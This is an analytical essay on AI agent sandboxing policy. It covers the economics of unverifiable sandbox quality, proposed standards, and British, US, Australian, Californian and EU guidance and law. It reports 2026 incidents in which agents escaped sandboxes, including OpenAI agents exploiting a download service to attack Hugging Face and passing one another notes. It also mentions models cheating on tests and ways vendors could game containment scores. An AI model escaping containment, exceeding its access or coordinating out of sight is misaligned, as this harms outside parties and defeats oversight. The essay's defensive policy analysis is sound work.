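In October, Whiteley (2026) argued in *The AI escape is a red herring* that the real problem was that people can't tell a good sandbox from a bad one. *The Sandboxing Manifesto* similarly says the word "sandbox" has been "diluted until it guarantees nothing". Companies use it for containers, browser tabs and files of rules that run beside the agent they are supposed to contain.

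In his 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"*, the economist George Akerlof used the example of second-hand cars to explain what this sort of ignorance can do to a market. A seller knows whether a car is any good, but a buyer doesn't, so buyers offer a price based on the average car. Owners of the best cars won't sell at that price. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less, and more owners of decent cars decide not to sell.

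The same can happen with sandboxes. Suppose three firms sell sandboxes that cost them 2, 7 and 12 units per customer. Each is worth 1.5 times its cost to a customer who knows how strong it is, so the three are worth 3, 10.5 and 18 units. All three would sell if customers could tell them apart. Customers who can't will pay no more than the average value, 10.5. The firm with the strongest sandbox can't cover its cost of 12, so it leaves the market. The average value of the other two is 6.75, below the second firm's cost of 7, so that firm leaves too. Only the weakest sandbox remains, even though customers who knew the strength of the other two would have paid enough to cover their costs. Akerlof's own example used the same ratio between value to the buyer and value to the seller, but with quality spread evenly down to zero, and no cars sold.

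The comparison isn't exact, because labs mostly include the sandbox with the agent, and people choose an agent for its model. A strong sandbox therefore probably won't drive a lab out of business. It's more likely that labs will put less effort into sandboxing, since a lab that spends months on a stricter sandbox gets complaints about blocked commands and little credit from customers, who can't see the difference.

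A more serious difference is that sandbox makers, unlike Akerlof's sellers, often don't know the quality of their own product. OpenAI had tested its sandbox and believed it worked. If the maker is mistaken, honest labelling won't help, and somebody has to find the flaws by attacking the sandbox.

Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licences among the things that help buyers. A lab could guarantee its sandbox by promising to pay for the damage from an escape, though the damage could be very large and the lab and the buyer might dispute the cause. Brand names help less than they do with cars, because a lab earns its reputation mainly from its models. A licence or certificate would have to be based on a test.

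Verifiable records of what a sandbox allowed or refused would also help. *Tracekit Box* reports no known way for an outsider to check this for the sandboxes of E2B, Anthropic and NVIDIA. Its developers were promoting a tool that fills this gap, so they had reason to look for it. Still, a customer whose data has leaked would want such a record, and an insurer probably would too.

### What a common score could do, and how firms could game it

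Whiteley's proposal to score containment would address the problem. If an independent body ran the tests, a lab with a strong sandbox would finally get some credit for it, as Chrome did at the Pwn2Own contests.

A single averaged score could do harm, though, because an attacker needs only one way through a sandbox. If TNG's six attacks counted equally, a sandbox that stopped five would score 83%, even if the attack it missed was sending data out and the customer's keys were stolen that way.

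The result would also depend on how the scorer weighted each property. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's measurements, arrakis used the fewest kinds of system call to the host, 5 in their light test against Daytona's 57, but it also let programs reach more of the 14 risky kernel features than any other product did. Depending on which measure they cited, companies could truthfully call arrakis the best or the worst of the five. The researchers refused to combine their results into one score because different customers need different protections.

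Sandbox makers would have other ways to game a score. A company could submit its strictest settings and ship looser ones. If the attacks were public, it could block those attacks but not similar ones. A score that counted published flaws would favor products that nobody had examined. A company could also keep advertising a good result long after better models had appeared.

Some of these tricks are easy to prevent. The testing body could buy the product as an ordinary customer would, keep the default settings and keep some of its attacks secret. It could publish separate results for files, the network, the host and connected services, along with the product's version, the attacking model, how long that model had and the date. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also record "inconclusive" separately from a pass or a fail, which stops a seller from presenting an unfinished test as a success. A company's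 security staff could use a table of these results, though it is harder to advertise than a single number.

A written argument may work better than a score for the environments inside labs, which outsiders can't buy and attack. OpenAI's proposed safety cases would cover technical safeguards, how staff run them, and investigations of past misbehaviour. The cases could include the download service and the missed alert, neither of which a product test would have caught. But the lab writes the argument itself, which is a weakness. OpenAI also concedes that such cases would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour not seen before.

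### Whether better isolation would have held

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, took up the wider dispute on 30 September in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026). He says he is mostly trying to referee other people's arguments. He tries not to work on AI, so he has less at stake than most of those people.

One side thinks that OpenAI's sandbox was badly designed and that a good one would have held. Horatau (2026), a security engineer, argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that giving every agent access to the same networked service was "just bad design" rather than a sign of remarkable ability in the models, and that OpenAI had not built the environment to run hostile code.

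Shortly after the attack, security experts told a trade publication that labs may have to test the most dangerous models behind an air gap, meaning on machines with no connection to any outside network (Alspach, 2026, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*). Agents couldn't then use a flaw in a download service to reach the internet, because the service wouldn't be connected to it. Staff could copy in any software the agents need before the test starts.

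Green's account of the incident also supports this side. When OpenAI rebuilt the download service in July, it did not fix a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks, even though a fix was available. The models' skill therefore can't fully explain the incident.

OpenAI has since accepted much of this advice, and its research models now train in offline environments. But that doesn't prove that better isolation would have been enough in July. The agents found and combined several unknown flaws, and OpenAI's later tests also revealed ways out of hardened machines. Removing the shared service would have closed the route the agents took, but it is impossible to know whether they would have found another.

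Horatau doesn't argue for relying on isolation alone. Engineers have struggled with sandboxes for more than 30 years, and browser makers now assume that theirs will eventually fail, so they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. Horatau complains that OpenAI did not make the same assumption.

### Why others want more than a sandbox

The other side doubts that labs can keep finding holes faster than their models do. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the outside investigators of the attack, told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments was a "losing battle". She argued that a lab can strengthen its sandboxes, but its agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for new holes if they have the same motives (Sabin 2026, *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*).

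This argument is about the long run. It assumes that models will get better at breaking out faster than defenders get better at building sandboxes, although defenders can use the same models to look for holes, as OpenAI did. It also assumes that models will still have motives to break out. Cotra wants researchers, labs and governments to set minimum standards so that models no longer have a reason to cheat on tests. If that worked, a hole in a sandbox would matter less because fewer agents would look for it.

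A separate objection concerns how much access agents are given, and it applies even if the sandbox has no flaws. Anthropic writes in *How we contain Claude across products* that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. That level of access is now routine because it makes developers more productive.

Anthropic divides the risk into the chance of a failure and the damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the chance, while wider access has increased the possible damage. If the chance of a serious failure falls from 1 in 1,000 tasks to 1 in 10,000, but the damage from one becomes 20 times as large, the expected damage doubles. A sandbox limits the damage only where the company using it is willing to withhold access. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in the view that withholding access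 isn't worth it, but its customers are also choosing to grant access.

CoSAI, an industry coalition that publishes guidance on AI security, gives an example of an agent causing harm while staying within its permitted limits. The agent was allowed to use a gym's booking system, but nothing restricted whose reservation it could act on. A sandbox controls whether an agent can reach a system. CoSAI argues that companies also need rules on what the agent may do there and on whose behalf, and that an agent passing a job to another agent should never pass on more authority than it has.

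Green also argues, in a passage Willison quoted, that the notes OpenAI's agents left for one another show the ingredients of a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Personal agents could pass on harmful instructions in the same way through email, Slack or shared documents. A sandbox can't block those messages without making the agent useless. Green had seen no such worm outside a laboratory, though OpenAI's researchers had shown that models will pass on instructions that copy themselves.

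OpenAI is on this side, because it believes that isolation alone could not contain its most capable models. In November, it listed sandboxing alongside alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring. In training, it now also rewards models for recognising a broken task and asking for help or stopping, and is teaching them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. The evidence from its October tests supports the view that isolation is not enough, though that view also suits the company, since it makes the July attack look more like a hard problem that everyone shares and less like a mistake.

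Monitoring and training also have weaknesses, so they can't simply replace sandboxes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

The British institute, which has no product to sell, stopped its riskiest hacking tests in the summer in response to its own incident. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most of its testing only after making these changes.

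### What each position would put into a standard

The dispute has practical consequences because the two sides would write different requirements.

| | Isolation first | Several layers |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Required of the sandbox | No services shared between agents, no route to the internet for dangerous tests, prompt security updates | The same, as a minimum |
| Required beyond the sandbox | Monitoring in case the barrier fails | Limits on what an agent may do with each account, monitoring that can stop it, and evidence of how the model behaves |
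| How an inspector could check | Attack the environment; examine its connections and software versions | Also stage misbehaviour and time the response; review how the model was trained and tested |
| Main weakness | Fits badly where an agent needs email, accounts or the web | Harder to measure, and monitoring may get less reliable |

For a lab's own hacking tests, those who favor isolation have the better argument. The agents seldom need the live internet, the models are at their most dangerous, and a strict barrier somewhat inconveniences the lab but doesn't lose it customers. AISI's summer incident shows what can go wrong without such a barrier. A standard for these tests could reasonably start with an offline environment and require the lab to justify each connection.

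The case for several layers is stronger for agents that customers use. An agent that reads mail and makes bookings has to reach outside systems, and CoSAI's example shows that it can do harm without breaking any barrier. Such an agent could be certified as safe under a standard that covered only isolation, even though the standard would not address its most likely failures. But isolation is much easier to inspect than the causes of a model's behavior, so a committee that wants clear tests may prefer the narrower standard.

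Cotra's warning is also relevant to how long a certificate should last. If a lab puts a more capable model into a sandbox that passed testing with an older one, the old result no longer covers the risk, so the lab would have to retest the sandbox before relying on it.

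## How governments, standards bodies and courts could turn the practice into a requirement

Between July and November 2026, government agencies in Britain, the United States and Australia published advice on containing AI agents. None of it is binding, but voluntary advice can gain force later, because a statute can refer to it and a court can use it to decide whether a company was careless.

### What the agencies ask for

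The most detailed document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October by NIST, the US standards institute, and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA. It contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. NIST wrote its part through its centre for AI standards, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the new term doesn't mean that the advice covers only some future kind of system. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) called the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during model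 tests.

Several of the practices would have helped at OpenAI in July. The agencies recommend that labs use infrastructure once and then discard it, and that agents communicate only through intended channels. Either measure would have made the message board harder to create. The agencies also recommend a strict list of permitted network connections where possible, and a monitored gateway for any necessary traffic. After an incident, a lab should verify its containment before it restarts the agents. Johnson reports that senior executives should take part in that decision once they know the risks.

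A gateway alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI's download service was a gateway of sorts and the agents took it over. The agencies address this by telling labs to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and flaws. This is good advice, but it is hard to check whether a lab has followed it. An auditor can easily see whether a list of permitted sites exists, but not whether engineers designed the whole network assuming that parts of it would fail.

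The document is mainly about the internal setting, as its definition of an incident shows. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. An agent that obeys a prompt injection is following an attacker's instructions, so the agencies don't treat the injection as the primary cause of such an incident. The definition therefore leaves out prompt injection, the main danger to customers, although the agencies add that the practices may also suit companies that deploy these agents.

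Britain divides the work between two bodies. One of them, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published interim advice on 20 August for organisations that build or run agents. Press accounts differ on when the advice calls for a sandbox. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC recommended robust sandboxes for higher-risk uses, while DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that agents should always run in a sandbox. By DIGIT's account, a developer who runs Claude Code with its default settings, and so without a sandbox, is not following the advice. Both report that the NCSC advises organisations to block network access by default where possible. DIGIT adds that the NCSC considers a disconnected environment with tools downloaded in advance the most robust choice for especially risky work.

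AISI addressed developers in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026 after the prime minister pledged to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely. AISI wrote that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that it wanted to help establish practices that "could later inform formal technical standards". It also stressed that it was not seeking to mandate anything, which it has no power to do anyway. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot legally make companies even share their models and depends on the labs' goodwill. That dependence gives it good reason to be careful about criticising a lab's weak sandbox.

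The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November. It is for organisations that test a model's hacking ability or prepare it for cyber defence, particularly where agents can run code or testers have switched off the model's safeguards. ASD tells them to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, to use short-lived credentials, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

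ASD's November guidance explicitly excludes production environments, where agents do real work. For those, it refers readers to a separate document from May, which New Zealand's NCSC also published as *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026). In July, ASD (2026) had recommended isolating agents used in cyber defence as one of several overlapping protections. Separate texts are sensible because the two settings need different limits, but nobody can cite the November guidance as a standard for products.

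| Publisher | Date in 2026 | Mainly for | Main request | Force |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| British NCSC | 20 August | Organisations running agents | Sandboxes, with networks blocked by default where possible | Interim advice |
| AISI | 12 October | Frontier developers | Help to develop shared technical practices | None; may inform later standards |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | October | Organisations training or testing capable agents | Strict network limits, and verified containment before restarting | Voluntary |
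| ASD | 12 November | Organisations testing AI for cyber work | Contained tests with a rehearsed shutdown | Guidance; excludes production |

A British parliamentary committee thinks voluntary arrangements are no longer enough. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. One is insufficient control over internal deployment, training and containment, and in the heading of that chapter the committee calls for containment to be "enforceable". Others are the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to stop a deployment. The committee also raises the possibility of a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It can only make recommendations, so the government would still have to propose a law and Parliament would have to pass it.

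### NIST's catalogue of controls

A slower NIST project to develop overlays may eventually matter more than the October guidance. An overlay is a selection of controls from SP 800-53, adapted to a particular kind of system. NIST maintains SP 800-53 as a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must apply to their systems. The catalogue already contains controls close to sandboxing. One requires an organisation to block network traffic by default and allow it by exception, and another describes isolated environments for opening suspicious files.

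NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* proposes overlays for single agents, groups of agents and AI developers, among other uses. If one of these overlays included sandboxing, federal agencies could cite it when requiring sandboxes from suppliers, which would give those suppliers a reason to build them.

Federal controls written for AI agents will probably arrive about two years after the products they cover. Codex has had a sandbox since April 2025, while a January plan in NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) places the volume on agents last of five and schedules the series to be final in 2027. The only outline NIST had posted by October covered predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify.

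NIST is also working on vocabulary. Its draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) defines terms for attacks on AI systems and ways to limit them, and is meant to inform later standards. Shared definitions matter because a rule that requires a "sandbox" would achieve little while sellers use the word so loosely.

A formal standard would also need a way to turn test results into a claim about a system. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes fifteen measurements and a weakest-link rule, under which a claim can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. A seller with excellent results on file access and poor ones on network access could not average the two.

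### A common way to call a sandbox

Industry has moved faster on a different kind of standard. On 22 October, the Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after MCP, announced that it had taken on OpenSandbox, a free project for creating and controlling sandboxes. The foundation's *The Sandbox as an Agent Primitive* (2026) describes the problem OpenSandbox addresses, which is that each sandbox provider has its own commands for starting a sandbox, connecting it to a network and deleting it. A developer therefore has to rewrite part of an agent to switch providers.

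OpenSandbox puts a common interface in front of them, so an agent sends the same requests whether the operator has chosen Docker or Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. When an agent needs to test some code, it asks a server to create a sandbox. The server checks the request and passes it to the operator's chosen system. Once the sandbox is running, the agent sends commands to a small program inside it, which runs them and returns the results. The agent or a timer then ends the sandbox.

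This standardises how software calls a sandbox, but not how strongly the sandbox must isolate the agent. One operator could answer the request with a container that has open internet access and can see the host's files, while another could use a carefully isolated machine with no network access. Both would follow the protocol, and the agent might not be able to tell them apart. The foundation acknowledges that "each runtime handles execution in its own way."

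A shared interface could still improve security indirectly. If switching takes an afternoon instead of a month, a company can replace a weak sandbox when a better one appears. Testers could also write one set of attacks and run it against every product that supports the interface. If Katz and Shapiro's model holds here, smaller providers will support OpenSandbox before the market leaders do.

AISI's free software is spreading in a similar way, with more guidance on how strong the isolation should be. AISI released sandboxing tools that plug into Inspect, its program for testing models, and has helped the US centre for AI standards with them. The tools come with instructions for matching a sandbox to the risk of each test. Operators still have to check each installation, since Kimi K3 escaped through a misconfigured copy of AISI's software.

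### What the laws mention

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. Among other subjects, the framework must cover how the developer protects unreleased model weights from theft and how it handles risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law doesn't mention sandboxes or isolation, so a developer could describe its sandboxes under either subject, or rely on monitoring and write little about them.

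According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), part of a Carnegie Endowment team's report on the law, California lets companies design and disclose their own practices because they hold most of the expertise, and lets government bodies check their claims. The state aims to gather evidence before writing stricter rules.

One item on California's list requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. This gives official guidance some indirect force. A lab can still reject the advice of NIST, NSA and CISA, but it would be awkward to publish a framework that ignored the most detailed federal text on containing agents.

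California's incident reports may omit many escapes. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. If nobody is hurt, a model's behaviour can still count if the model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to bring it out, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they copied private code but hurt nobody, so lawyers could argue about whether the attack qualified.

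New York and Illinois modeled their laws on SB 53, according to Ziosi, so those laws probably don't specify particular techniques either. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California normally allows 15 days to report them. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits could make a large difference if auditors examine the test environments as well as the paperwork.

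The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a safety and security chapter for the most capable models. The chapter's section on insider threats treats the model itself as a possible insider and lists sandboxes, such as virtual machines and isolated code execution, as a way to stop it from copying its own weights out of the company. Signatories can use a different measure if it achieves the same objective.

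The code is voluntary, but it helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce serious risks and to maintain adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that refuses the code has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. The European clause is therefore the closest thing to a legal requirement for sandboxes in the internal setting, but its narrow purpose is to keep model weights from getting out. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without taking their own weights with them, so a sandbox could keep the weights in and still fail to protect outsiders. Other parts of the code, on reducing the risk of cyberattacks and loss of control, would have to cover such attacks.

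### How a published promise becomes enforceable

A lab that describes its sandboxes in a blog post can usually abandon them later, as Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause. California's SB 53 makes commitments binding if a large developer chooses to put them in its framework. The developer must follow that framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

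OpenAI gives staff 30 minutes to clear a serious alert. If the company wrote that rule into its California framework and then let a run continue for three hours with such an alert uncleared, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty even if no harm followed. If the rule exists only in an announcement, the attorney general would need another legal basis for seeking one.

Deception law can hold companies to what they say about sandboxing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads consumers about something that matters to them, and it has often used this power over security claims. In 2020 it accused Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption while providing a weaker kind. Zoom settled without admitting the allegations and agreed to set up a security programme. Anthropic says its sandbox fully isolates a successful prompt injection, and a claim like that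 could attract the same scrutiny if a product fell far short of it. The FTC would find it harder to act on claims about a lab's internal sandboxes, because few consumers choose a chatbot on that basis.

Enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a precise commitment such as "no test of hacking ability will have a live internet connection" is easier to break, and to prove broken, than "we use appropriate isolation". A lab can also remove a promise it finds inconvenient, since SB 53 allows a developer to revise its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Whether promises about sandboxes are worth enforcing will therefore depend largely on how much detail California expects from a framework, which Ziosi treats as one of the choices the state still has to make.

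### Buyers and insurers

A large customer can set requirements by contract without waiting for governments, standards bodies or courts. A bank, for example, could require that agents run with network access blocked by default, that the sandbox not start without its protections in place, and that the supplier report any known escape within three days. Several products already have settings that would let the bank check the first two.

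The US government could have the same effect on a larger scale, but its rules are incomplete. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal regulation, argues that a new weapon must meet procurement standards and pass independent testing before deployment, while AI faces no equivalent requirements. The Pentagon nevertheless spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring commercial AI quickly into military and intelligence work. NIST's overlay for agents would fill part of that gap if purchasing officers used it.

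Insurers have made a security practice a condition of coverage before. Cyber insurers began asking applicants whether they used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. In 2022, the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a policy, alleging that the customer had wrongly said it used multi-factor authentication. The customer soon agreed to the cancellation. A company that falsely claims to sandbox its agents could lose its coverage in the same way.

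Whether a company uses sandboxes is a poor question for an insurance application, because "yes" could describe very different levels of protection. Insurers may find it easier to exclude the risk from coverage. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion leaves the customer to bear the loss, which gives it some incentive to be careful but doesn't specify what precautions to take.

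### Rivals who agree on a standard

AI labs could also write their own standard, but agreements between competitors are subject to antitrust law. American courts judge technical standards by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition, and generally accept those that help buyers. In 2014, the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Labs that told one another about failed sandbox designs, without discussing prices or release dates, would run fairly little antitrust risk.

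The antitrust risk is greater when a standard excludes a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited new members to a standards association and paid for them to attend its meeting, where the recruits voted down a proposal to allow plastic pipes. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not immune from antitrust law. Labs could do something similar by agreeing that only one large company's sandbox format counts as secure, which would hurt smaller suppliers even if their products were no weaker.

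A safety motive does not fully protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its members could refuse to bid competitively because competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. Labs could agree to isolate hacking tests with very little effect on competition, but an agreement that nobody will train a stronger model until every lab has rebuilt its sandboxes looks much more like rivals agreeing to limit what they produce. The labs would be wise to get a government to require such a pause or grant an exemption first.

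### Custom as evidence of reasonable care

A court can impose a requirement without a new statute. Under negligence law, someone who fails to take reasonable care can be made to pay for the resulting harm. A judge or jury decides what care was reasonable, and other companies' practices are the obvious evidence to consider.

The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so the captains missed forecasts that led other tugs to seek shelter. The tugs' owners argued that tug companies did not generally supply radios. Judge Learned Hand agreed that common practice is usually a fair guide to reasonable care, but held that it isn't decisive, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available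 devices." He concluded that the owners should have provided radios, since a reliable one was cheap.

The trial judge had found that radios were almost universal on tugs along that coast, since many captains brought their own. Hand counted only the radios that owners supplied and found no general custom. Judges could just as easily disagree about whether sandboxing is customary among AI companies, because every leading maker of coding agents offers a sandbox but several leave it off by default.

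After its agents attacked real people in the summer, AISI justified giving them open internet access and disabling filters by saying that these "have been common practice in frontier AI evaluations." That is relevant evidence, and it makes the institute look less careless than if no one else had done the same. An American court following Hand could still find that the common practice was careless. AISI soon tightened its controls.

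Monitoring could produce a similar argument. According to Johnson, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier labs customarily leave nearly all the monitoring of models under test to other AI systems, because there is too much data for people to read. The American agencies warned the same month against relying only on AI for this. A victim's lawyer could use that guidance to show that the industry had lagged, and a lab's lawyer could answer that no team of people could have read the records in time. Courts often admit voluntary standards as evidence in such disputes, so voluntary guidance may matter a good deal after an incident.

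The legal scholar Richard Epstein argued in *The Path to The T.J. Hooper* (1992) that custom deserves more weight than Hand gave it when the parties have an agreement, and less when the victim is a stranger. Customers and suppliers can bargain over safety, so their usual practice reflects what both were willing to pay for, but nobody bargained on behalf of Hugging Face. On this view, custom is a reasonable guide for agents that companies sell but a poor one for dangerous tests inside labs, where the industry saves money by skipping precautions and outsiders suffer the harm.

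### When a sandbox is worth its cost

If custom doesn't settle whether a precaution was required, a court can use the test Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while the man in charge of it was away. Under this test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden, *B*, is less than *P* × *L*, where *P* is the probability of harm without the precaution and *L* is the size of the loss.

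Suppose a sandbox would cost a lab $2 million, and without it there is a 5% chance that an agent escapes and causes a $100 million loss. The expected loss is 5% of $100 million, or $5 million. That is more than the sandbox would cost, so the lab is negligent if it doesn't use one.

This assumes that the sandbox removes the whole risk. A real sandbox only reduces the risk, and it can slow research as well as take up engineers' time. That full burden should then be compared with the expected loss that the sandbox prevents.

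| Invented case | Full cost | Expected loss prevented | Negligent to go without? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Sandbox removes the whole 5% risk | $2 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Sandbox cuts the risk from 5% to 1% | $2 million | $4 million | Yes |
| Weak sandbox cuts the risk from 5% to 4% | $2 million | $1 million | No |
| Sandbox removes the risk but also delays research worth $4 million | $6 million | $5 million | No |

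The third case shows why the difficulty of measuring a sandbox's strength is also a legal problem. The $2 million sandbox is worth its cost only if it reduces the risk by more than two percentage points, and few witnesses could honestly testify to a difference that small. Labs would certainly use the argument in the fourth case, since each can claim that delay is very expensive. A court might be sceptical of a figure that depends on the lab's own forecast of its success. It might also ask whether a cheaper measure, such as disconnecting only the hacking tests, would have prevented most of the harm.

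The result changes as labs learn more. A lab that reasonably put the chance of an escape at 1% in early 2026 would have faced an expected loss of $1 million, less than the cost of the sandbox, so omitting it could have been reasonable. After the disclosures of that summer, a lab could hardly defend so low an estimate for similar tests, and running them without the sandbox could be negligent.

Courts rarely do this arithmetic openly, and juries usually hear a more general instruction about reasonable care. Many American courts also limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a company that spends millions investigating a break-in that caused no injury or physical damage might recover little. A victim who never learns which lab's agent was responsible can't sue.

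### The case for rules now and the risk of a weak design

Those obstacles are a good argument for formal rules, which can apply before anyone suffers harm. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* argues that, without agreed standards, regulators can't set requirements, examiners have nothing to enforce, and courts are less certain about liability. It proposes that federal agencies publish hazard levels for AI within six months, with safeguards for each, much as the government already does for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A penalty could also start the chain of adoption in the five-lab example.

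The opposite worry is that lawmakers will require the wrong kind of sandbox. If a rule in June 2026 had required labs to run hacking tests in containers without a direct internet connection, OpenAI's set-up would have complied. The company could have passed an inspection a few weeks before its agents reached the internet through the download service, and passing might have made staff even less inclined to act on the alert.

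Password rules are an example of early advice that lasted too long. In 2003, NIST recommended mixing character types in passwords and changing them regularly. People responded with predictable patterns, such as adding one to a number at the end. NIST reversed the advice in 2017, and its original author said he regretted much of it. Many organisations still kept the old rules for years because auditors and contracts required them. Sandboxes are changing much faster than passwords did, and NIST, NSA and CISA expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details of their guidance.

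Ziosi describes the choice as an evidence dilemma, in which acting too early can entrench ineffective policies and waiting can leave society exposed. SB 53 requires disclosure first. That was reasonable in 2025, but events in the summer of 2026 supplied much of the missing evidence, at least about hacking tests. Labs and their suppliers left connections open without checking them, and a lab restarted a test before it understood an earlier alert. A legislature can prohibit both practices without knowing which kind of microVM is best.

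A rule could specify the required result and let the lab choose the design. For example, it could require that no single compromised service give an agent in a hacking test a route to the internet, and that the lab demonstrate this by attacking the environment with its most capable model before each new series of tests. Such a rule would remain useful through changes in technology better than a list of approved products would. But enforcing it would take inspectors who can tell a serious attack from a token one, and governments have few of them. AISI has some of the necessary skill but cannot compel labs to comply. The parliamentary committee's proposals would require Britain either to give it that power or to build a regulator that can draw on its staff.
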